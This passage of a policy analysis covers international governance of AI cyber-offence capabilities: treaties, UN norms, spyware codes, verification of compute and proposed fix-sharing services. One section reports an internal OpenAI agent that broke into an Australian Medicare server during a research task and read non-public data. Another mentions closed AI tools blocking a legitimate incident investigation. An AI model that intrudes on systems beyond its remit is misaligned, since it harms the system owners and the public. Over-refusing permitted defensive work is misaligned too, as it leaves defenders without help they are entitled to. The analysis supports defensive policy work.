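Both treaties deal with criminals and do not restrict governments' own spying. The UN text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each member to make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". Someone who broke into Anthropic's network to steal the weights of Mythos would be committing this crime. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it probably committed it too. Distillation is harder to classify as this crime because the customer has an account and may only have broken the terms of use.

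Article 11 requires members to outlaw producing, selling or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" the treaty's hacking offences, but only if the person also intends it to be used for such an offence. The article doesn't cover a frontier model whose maker designed it for general use and sells it for lawful work. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to write exploits, would fall outside it because OpenAI offers the model for authorised testing. The article would cover a ransomware gang that asked a model for an exploit, or a thief who sold stolen passwords to restricted accounts.

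A country can also opt out of most of Article 11 and leave hacking programs legal, as long as it bans the sale and distribution of passwords and similar credentials. The Budapest Convention has the same structure and nearly the same exception. The treaties help AI companies keep intruders out, but they don't determine which customers should get access.

### When is a security researcher a criminal?

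Both treaties protect authorised testing. A tester hired by the hospital can build a malicious X-ray image, and a researcher who examines her own copy of the program on her own machine is not accessing anyone else's system.

Researchers run into legal difficulty when they test a live system without permission. For example, a researcher might notice that the hospital's server is running the flawed version, send it one harmless image to confirm the problem, and report it that afternoon. Under the UN treaty's basic definition, she has committed illegal access because she entered the system intentionally and had no right to, and her good motive is not a defence.

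Members can make their laws less strict. Azerbaijan declared that it would punish illegal access only when someone defeats security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest or criminal purpose. The researcher would probably be safe from prosecution there if she took no data. A country that copied the basic definition could prosecute her for the same act, and she might not know which country the server was in.

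The treaty lists recognising security researchers' contributions among the measures that countries "may" take to prevent crime. This applies only to the extent that domestic law permits, and only when the contributions improve products and services for customers in that country. It gives researchers no right they could use in court. CyberScoop published a further criticism that the separate offence of seriously hindering a computer system could cover simulated attacks. The risk is real for a test that crashes a server, but much smaller for one that only reads a version number.

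HackerOne (2024), a company that pays researchers on behalf of its clients, urged governments to add protection for good-faith research to their national laws. It has a commercial interest in this, but Guinchard (2022) had already made an academic case for adding a public-interest defence to the Budapest Convention and EU law as well. A defence would let a court weigh what the researcher did, why she did it and whether she reported the flaw. AI makes this more urgent because a model can help an amateur find a flaw in a live system within an hour, and many of those amateurs will want to report it. It also makes the defence easier to abuse, because an intruder can have a model draft a vulnerability report in case he is caught.

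### More crimes before the first ones take effect

Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and are due to meet in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's proposed offences include extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all for other intentional acts that use computers to cause substantial harm.

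Russia started the process and wanted a treaty on "extremism" and "subversion", but got one mainly on hacking and fraud, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts. It now plans to ratify the treaty with reservations, and the protocol gives it a second chance to add the offences it originally wanted. Critics had already warned that authoritarian governments could misuse the treaty, and Tennant reports that the big technology companies stayed away from the signing.

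A Chinese proposal would allow countries to hold a provider of technical support liable if it knew, or should have known, that criminals were using its services. If a court counted a model's answers as technical support, an AI company such as Anthropic might have to defend its filters whenever a customer misused its model. That could lead companies to monitor use better, but also to refuse legitimate researchers more often.

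Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU want evidence of a gap before anyone adds an offence. Anjum and Abdalla agree, and point out that the treaty applies to hacking whatever technology the hacker uses. They are right about a person who uses AI to break in, but the treaty fits less well when an AI agent breaks in and nobody told it to, because every hacking offence in the treaty requires intent.

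Security researchers may have little say in this. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how outside groups could take part in the treaty's future conferences, and later talks were largely closed to those groups.

### The norms of 2015

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all countries to follow them, and every member state reaffirmed them in 2021. Four of the norms are directly relevant to AI hacking tools.

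Under the first norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. If British investigators told Washington that a gang was attacking hospitals from servers in Virginia, the United States would be expected to take reasonable steps to stop it. The norm doesn't require a government to monitor every server, and a government that avoids finding out can say it did not know. Some states consider a similar duty legally binding because the International Court of Justice applied one to minefields off Albania in 1949, but others have not accepted that it applies to computers.

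A second norm covers critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. States should protect their own and should not intentionally damage anyone else's in breach of international law. The norm probably permits the preparation that worries defenders most, because preparation alone does no damage. Examples include the leaked Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbours' infrastructure and an American implant lying dormant in a foreign power grid.

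States should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. Nobody has defined "malicious", and the word describes a ransomware kit better than an AI model that can also write payroll software. The United States could present its early testing of closed models as compliance, but it exempted open-weight models. China could argue that GLM-5.3 is a coding model and that Z.ai strengthened its safeguards before publishing it. The export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement are more specific, but China is not a member.

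Under the last of the four norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The norm does not specify who should receive a report or how soon, so China can claim that its 48-hour rule respects it, and the United States can claim the same of its secret reviews. The December warning about cryptography shows how little the norm requires, since the NSA arguably satisfied the wording by recommending a remedy while keeping the weakness itself secret.

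### A permanent place to talk

Since March 2026, governments have discussed these norms in a permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism. It replaced a series of temporary groups, the last of which finished in July 2025 with the agreement described in Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The Mechanism covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. It will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

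At the first meeting of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security, on 30 and 31 March, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but could not agree on the agenda for the second meeting. Iran and Russia objected to the wording of one item, the EU and Canada refused to reopen it, and the United States reserved its position, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

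Governments met again in New York from 20 to 24 July and made 324 statements. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, emphasises Moscow's call for legally binding agreements. The United Nations' transcript of the last day, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), shows more practical concerns. Thailand wanted the new working group on capacity-building to cover AI and post-quantum cryptography. Zimbabwe warned against help that creates technological dependence, and praised a directory of whom to call in other governments during an incident. India is paying for a website where countries can find training and assistance.

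López asked delegations for flexibility because they take every decision by consensus, and warned them against "an endless negotiation over every word". Two working groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December. So far the Mechanism has organised its own work but produced no new rules about AI.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the earlier groups reached agreement partly because their mandates were about to expire, while a permanent body can always postpone a difficult question until next year. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models, so after a year's delay, anyone may be able to download the tools in question. The Mechanism is better suited to slow work such as expanding the contact directory, which would be useful in almost any crisis.

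### Do the rules for spyware fit AI companies?

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools, above all spyware. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. Just over twenty governments supported the code at first, including Britain, France, Japan and Ghana. The United States said later that month that it would join. Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based, was not among the first supporters.

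The code is based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments that support it agree to control exports, supervise their own use of hacking tools, and use their buying power to reward responsible suppliers. The code also encourages them to have a process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities they hold. Nobody checks whether they do these things, and a government that ignores the code faces only criticism.

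The Process covers companies that offer ready-made products or services for penetrating computer systems. Read literally, this includes OpenAI when it sells GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red, and Anthropic when it gives testers Mythos for writing exploits. Fable fits this description poorly because most of its users never try to penetrate computer systems.

The part of the code about government customers applies best to AI companies. If the NSA uses Mythos in offensive operations, as reports suggest, it is roughly comparable to a police force that has bought spyware, and the code's questions about who authorises each use and who reviews it afterwards are the right ones. The code is less useful for the companies' other problems. A spyware firm typically has a modest number of government clients and can refuse the worst of them. An AI company has to decide about thousands of hospitals, banks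 and researchers, protect weights that a foreign government may want to steal, and stop its own agents from attacking third parties.

### The OpenAI agent in Medicare's computers

An OpenAI agent did this in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent, which was internal and ran without the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from a health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

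The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and testing runs. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, which was 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay. Prime Minister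 Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the UN.

OpenAI had no right to enter the server and has accepted this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for both the access and its response. It is much less clear whether anyone committed a crime. Australian law, like the treaties, generally requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI had asked the agent to do research. The Budapest Convention, to which Australia and the United States both belong, also makes companies liable for poor supervision, but only when it allowed a human being to commit the offence, and the agent was not human.

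American law might reach further. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has yet applied the main US hacking statute to a frontier model, but sees a basis for liability in older cases. One is the conviction of Robert Morris, whose program spread across university and military computers in 1988 and did damage he had not directed. Morris wrote his program to break into other people's machines, though, which weakens the comparison. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if there were a second intrusion of the same kind, because OpenAI would by then have known what its agents might do.

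OpenAI also probably did not break a legal deadline by waiting. Breach-notification laws usually put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, because they were written for cases where the victim discovers an intrusion and the intruder hides it. In this case, only the intruder, OpenAI, knew. OpenAI handled the matter as coordinated disclosure and wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". That is how a researcher should report a flaw in someone else's product, but a poor way for a company to tell a government that it has broken into a government system. Albanese's complaint is fair whatever the law required, because a phone call on 12 August would have given Australia four more weeks to look for any other intruders who had used the same flaw.

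The United States probably owed Australia very little. There is no evidence that American officials directed the agent, so the intrusion was not an act of the US government. The norm about territory applies only to a state that knows what is happening, and nothing public shows that Washington knew in June. If OpenAI told US officials before it told Australian ones, Australia, as an ally, could reasonably have expected a warning, but no treaty clearly required one.

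Australia had a responsibility to its own citizens. Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should protect its systems, but this server carried out instructions from anyone who knew how to word them. An ordinary criminal could have found the same flaw. Services Australia also needs an inbox where staff read reports of break-ins as soon as they arrive.

Even if the UN treaty had been in force, it would have changed almost nothing, because the United States has not signed it and the treaty's offences require intent. The missing rule would require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system to tell the owner within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, through a contact staffed around the clock. Australia can impose this on companies that do business there, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A rule shared between countries would spare a developer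 from working out dozens of national ones while its engineers are still investigating.

### What did governments promise in November?

| | Content | Who supports it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries, ten companies | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | No signatories, as it is a request | None yet |
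| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Britain, which will seek support through the G20 | Not yet decided |

The Paris Call comes closest to addressing the Medicare problem, because its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. But according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI could have waited the same 83 days and still claimed to have kept its promise. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or most of the Chinese developers whose models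 anyone can download.

Having companies as signatories still helps. The UN norms address only states, but in August a company had the information Australia needed. A public promise also gives journalists and customers something to hold a company to.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for much more. He wants countries to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can raise the subject with every government but cannot make any of them agree. A year would be very fast by UN standards, since the cybercrime treaty took about five years from the first resolution to adoption and is still 37 ratifications short of entering into force. A short political agreement could meet his deadline, but a treaty with inspectors almost certainly could not.

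Britain's Manchester Compact is so far a plan for negotiations in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out its four subjects in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so a text it adopted would cover nearly all the leading developers. But the G20 does not normally make binding law, and it works by consensus, so the United States and China could each weaken any provision they dislike.

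Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The opposite order might work better for incident reporting. If Britain first required companies to report an intrusion by one of their models within 72 hours, it could bring the G20 a rule that had already withstood scrutiny by OpenAI's lawyers, instead of asking its members to agree on what "disclosure" means.

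## What international arrangement could work?

The most promising arrangement is an international service that uses a strong AI model to find software flaws and sends the fixes to everyone affected, without sharing the model itself. Nobody has built one, and it would probably need the consent of the US government and an American company. AI companies' own programmes already protect a lot of widely used software, and allowing appeals to an outside body would make them fairer. A treaty body could inspect large data centres within a few years, but it would be unlikely to find a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

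### Five tests and five designs

Any arrangement has to answer five questions:

1. Does protection reach the people who need it, including a water company with no security staff?
2. Do the means of attack (the model's weights, its exploits and the lists of unpatched flaws) stay with a few people?
3. Can outsiders check that everyone is following the rules?
4. Will those left out accept the arrangement, or work around it?
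5. Can it start before open-weight models catch up, which currently takes four to seven months?

Wide protection and tight containment are hard to combine. The table gives a rough judgement of each design.

| Design | Reaches those in need | Contains attack | Can be checked | Accepted by the excluded | Fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company programmes with published rules | Partly | Fairly well | If auditors get in | Not by China | Yes |
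| National licensing, allies exempt | Mostly allies | Fairly well | Within one country | No | Perhaps |
| International service sharing fixes | Yes, if they install them | Well | Mostly | Probably | Perhaps |
| Treaty body with inspectors | Only with added aid | At large sites | Partly | Only in return for access | No |
| Wide release to all defenders | Those with skilled staff | No | Little to check | Yes | Yes |

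### Company programmes with published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI would still choose their users, but they would apply the same published criteria, give reasons for refusals, and let a rejected applicant appeal to someone outside the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts tiered access but calls for shared standards and some recourse for people who are denied access. The differential access method could supply many of the criteria.

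There is good evidence that such programmes help defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, while still fixing reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The number exploited did not change, so the extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers.

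Firms outside the programme also received some of the benefit. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. But Mosk measured when manufacturers released fixes, not when customers installed them, and the comparison covered only large firms. By early June, open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic's project had reported to them.

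The main weakness is that a company can promise fair access and then lose the power to provide it, as happened to Anthropic in June. RUSI argues that a common standard would help companies resist government pressure, because each now negotiates with the government alone. A standard would not have stopped the Commerce Department's letter, but it might have helped OpenAI resist the request to delay GPT-5.6. Chinese firms would remain excluded, and Mosk warns of a growing gap in software security between countries. Even so, companies could set up an appeals panel within months, without waiting for any government.

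### National licences with exemptions for allies

A government could instead license the strongest models and agree in advance which allies may use them. The Biden administration tried something similar with a short-lived rule on chips and model weights, which exempted 18 allies and partners from most of its limits. Poland, a member of both NATO and the EU, was not on the list and complained.

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments that exported nuclear equipment formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China, which agree on which goods are sensitive and on what terms to sell them. This makes it harder for one supplier to win business by setting looser conditions. The arrangement is easier to maintain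 because few countries make the equipment and it has to be physically shipped to the buyer.

A suppliers' group for AI would need China to stop publishing its best models, because a Chinese company only has to upload a model's weights once to make them public. China would want a lot in return. Politics can also shape the exemptions such a group grants. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

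Licensing also depends on enough competent officials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require models to be tested before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the test would become a formality if the agency were understaffed.

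Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little to repair weak systems. Supporters of licensing can reply that voters can replace a government but not a company, and that a law can limit what officials do. The EU's AI Office, for example, gets its power to evaluate models from published law, while the NSA uses a classified threshold. It matters to allies who can change the list of exemptions, because if Washington can remove a country overnight, a Japanese bank is little safer than it was in June.

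### A service that shares fixes but not the model

An international service would hold a model, or rent one from a company, and use it to find vulnerabilities in software that its members nominate. Members would receive patches, warnings and help with installation, but no exploits or direct access to the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar structure, in which the United States and its allies would run a model centrally, much as an enrichment plant sells reactor fuel without handing over its machinery. The American think tank IFP has a national plan, Operation Patchlight, to fix open-source code with AI and help poorly funded defenders apply the patches.

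The fuel bank run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, is a useful precedent. The bank, in Kazakhstan, stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large power reactor, for countries that can't buy fuel on the market because of political or other disruptions. A country that trusts the bank has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Similarly, a country that could count on receiving fixes would have less reason to build or steal a hacking model.

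But a model falls behind within months, unlike uranium, which keeps for decades in storage. The IAEA also owns its uranium, whereas a service that rented Mythos could lose access as soon as the Commerce Department sent another letter. The service could protect itself by keeping a slightly older model on its own machines, for example in Switzerland. A cut-off would then set members back a few months, although the copy would be another target for thieves and would probably need American approval.

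Searching would be fairly cheap: 1,000 programs would cost about $20 million if they were as difficult to search as OpenBSD and Anthropic's costs for that search held. Repairs would be harder to pay for and organise, so the service should mostly hire engineers who can write and test patches. The service could start quickly if a few governments rented an existing model, but a larger group would take longer to reach agreement. For example, donors first offered money for the nuclear fuel bank in 2006, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

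This service would be easier for outsiders to check than most alternatives. Auditors from several countries could compare the log of what the model found with the reports the service sent to manufacturers. If the log listed a serious flaw that the service had never reported to the manufacturer, the auditors would know that someone had withheld it.

Security agencies would worry that one spy on the staff could copy reports of software flaws from around the world. The service could reduce that risk by searching a few products at a time and deleting each report once the flaw is fixed, but it would always hold some reports worth stealing. China could benefit from patches for shared software without joining, but it would probably not hand over WeChat's code.

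Members could also train their own model. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy and researchers, using newer techniques that let data centres in several countries work on the same training run. The paper acknowledges that Europe has only about a tenth of America's AI computing power and that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the largest scale. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also proposes a multinational partnership. Such a partnership might one day make the service independent, but the service should not wait for it to start.

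### A treaty with inspectors

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a narrow treaty on loss of control of AI and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The treaty would cover only models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train and whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. National governments would decide everything else. Stauffacher compares this to banking after 2008, when governments agreed on extra rules for the few banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

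Stauffacher expects most countries to refuse an international arrangement unless they also get access to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly promised not to acquire them in return for cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, set out in Article IV. Many developing countries think they received too little, so Stauffacher wants funding for shared computing centres and open models from the start. But a country that receives a full model capable of hacking also receives the means to attack. Sending software fixes and engineers would be a safer way to share the benefits.

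*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds an enforcement mechanism. An international agency would certify each country's AI rules, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. That would give most governments a strong reason to join, but China would have less reason, because it makes some of its own chips.

### Why a model is harder to guard than uranium

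The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors who find that much missing from a store know they have a problem. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A copied model can also be used for any number of attacks, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies were too different for an AI version of the IAEA to work well.

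Chips are a better match for uranium. They are physical objects, a single Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports such an agency and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people assume. The comparison is persuasive for training new models but much less so for using a finished one, which takes far fewer chips.

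Even nuclear inspectors see only part of what a country does. Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme. This led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves out the protocol, yet the agency's head called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* explains that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

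Good inspection doesn't guarantee peace either. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but other countries bombed Iran anyway. An AI agency could establish what a country had built, but governments would still have to decide what to do about it.

### What could inspectors check?

| What to check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellite images, electricity records | Works now unless someone hides the site well |
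| Declared data centres | Visits by inspectors | Ready now, but needs many staff |
| What the chips have been doing | Recording network traffic and repeating some calculations | Small pilots |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Security features in chips | Basic versions expected soon |
| Secret use and stolen copies | Spies, whistleblowers | No reliable method |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site can be before inspectors lose track of it. A data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Public information identifies the owners of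 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

Inspectors could therefore have a good chance of noticing a huge secret training project. But a spy agency that has stolen a model could probably run it on a container of 100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors can monitor how people use a model only if its weights stay in a few well-secured places. That level of security may take many years to achieve, and it is already too late to secure models that anyone can download.

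Researchers are developing ways to check what chips are doing in declared data centres without exposing trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could later repeat some of the cluster's work on a trusted machine and see whether the results matched. The device is still a schematic design.

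Others have begun building hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which records traffic and repeats calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, which could include this kind of hardware.

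*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining six largely independent layers, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. As a last resort, governments that didn't trust the monitoring could switch chips off and let rivals inspect them, an option *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses. For AI hacking tools, this would also shut down the model that defenders use.

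Testing the models themselves also has limits, because an inspector who measures how well a model hacks still needs proof that the company's customers or a government's spies are using the same version. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state to provide this proof, and that models are improving faster than testers' ability to measure them.

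Incident reports are easier to collect. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours to tell customers about an incident. The exchange would also inform other affected organisations, as OpenAI should have done sooner in Australia. Investigators could compare a company's reports with victims' accounts, but neither source would reveal a break-in that nobody had noticed.

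### Release the tools to every defender

Some people want to make powerful tools available to all defenders. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* takes a moderate approach, asking governments to expand trusted access and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities defensive AI and hands-on help. Organisations would use cheaper models for most searches and the best ones for the hardest problems.

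The Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed the incident exchange, also wants defenders to have models they can run themselves. Its case rests partly on the Hugging Face incident. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions because closed AI tools had blocked its investigation, which they could not distinguish from an attack. The alliance is more inclusive than the company programmes, since its members include China's Lenovo, which cannot use Mythos. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips people run them on.

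The obvious objection is that attackers would get the tools too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes open models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity, but acknowledges that this benefit can't be separated from the security risk. The alliance replies that closed systems don't stop determined attackers either, and that developers should combine openness with strong safeguards, testing and fast repairs.

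That reply is convincing for abilities that Kimi K3.1 Pro already gives everyone, but weak for a model that can take over Zero Energy, because publishing such a model's weights would give up several months of protection. OpenAI's proposal avoids this by spreading access and practical help without publishing the weights.

### One flaw in a water system

Suppose 3,000 water companies in 40 countries use the same controller to set the amount of chlorine in drinking water. A command meant for maintenance engineers changes the dose and requires no password. The manufacturer needs until 1 May to finish and test a patch, because a faulty one could stop the water supply. A typical water company installs it on 1 August.

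Under the international service, Kenya's cyber agency asks for a search on 1 March, and the model finds the flaw two days later. The service's engineers confirm it and send the manufacturer a draft patch. They don't warn every water company yet, because a leak would show attackers where to look. When the patch comes out on 1 May, attackers study it and build an exploit almost immediately, and the typical company is exposed for 92 days.

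Suppose a developer instead publishes an equally good model on 1 March. A skilled engineer at a water company in Rotterdam finds the flaw on 3 March and blocks remote access to her controllers that afternoon. A criminal also finds it and has a working exploit by 12 March. The typical company has nobody who can run the model, so it is exposed for 142 days, from 12 March to 1 August.

The service therefore spares most companies 50 days of exposure, while wide release protects Rotterdam almost two months earlier. If criminals already had a comparable model, staying silent would no longer prevent those 50 days of exposure and would only keep Rotterdam uninformed. The service would then do better to warn water companies at once and tell them how to block remote access. In either case, the 92 days after the patch are the largest part of the problem, and sending engineers to install the patch would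 help more than another search.

### Would Washington and Beijing join?

Neither the United States nor China seems ready to accept inspectors. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July, but supporting a new forum is a much smaller concession than admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs the support of both countries.

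The existing network of national AI institutes can do some of the technical work. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China (AI Security Institute, 2026). In 2025 it ran a joint test of AI agents that included cybersecurity (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Shared tests could help a licensing scheme or treaty, because governments would at least measure hacking ability the same way. But the network cannot demand access to a model, and NIST says its American member will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Chatham House also wants to use the network for crisis response, and suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for confidential talks between rivals.

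The United States and China said at a summit in May that they would resume their bilateral talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024. A modest first agreement could cover security flaws in water and hospital equipment that both countries use. Each country would promptly report the flaws it found to the manufacturer and help test the patch, without revealing which AI model had found them. Neither could prove that the other had reported everything, but each repair would protect people in both countries even if one side cheated.
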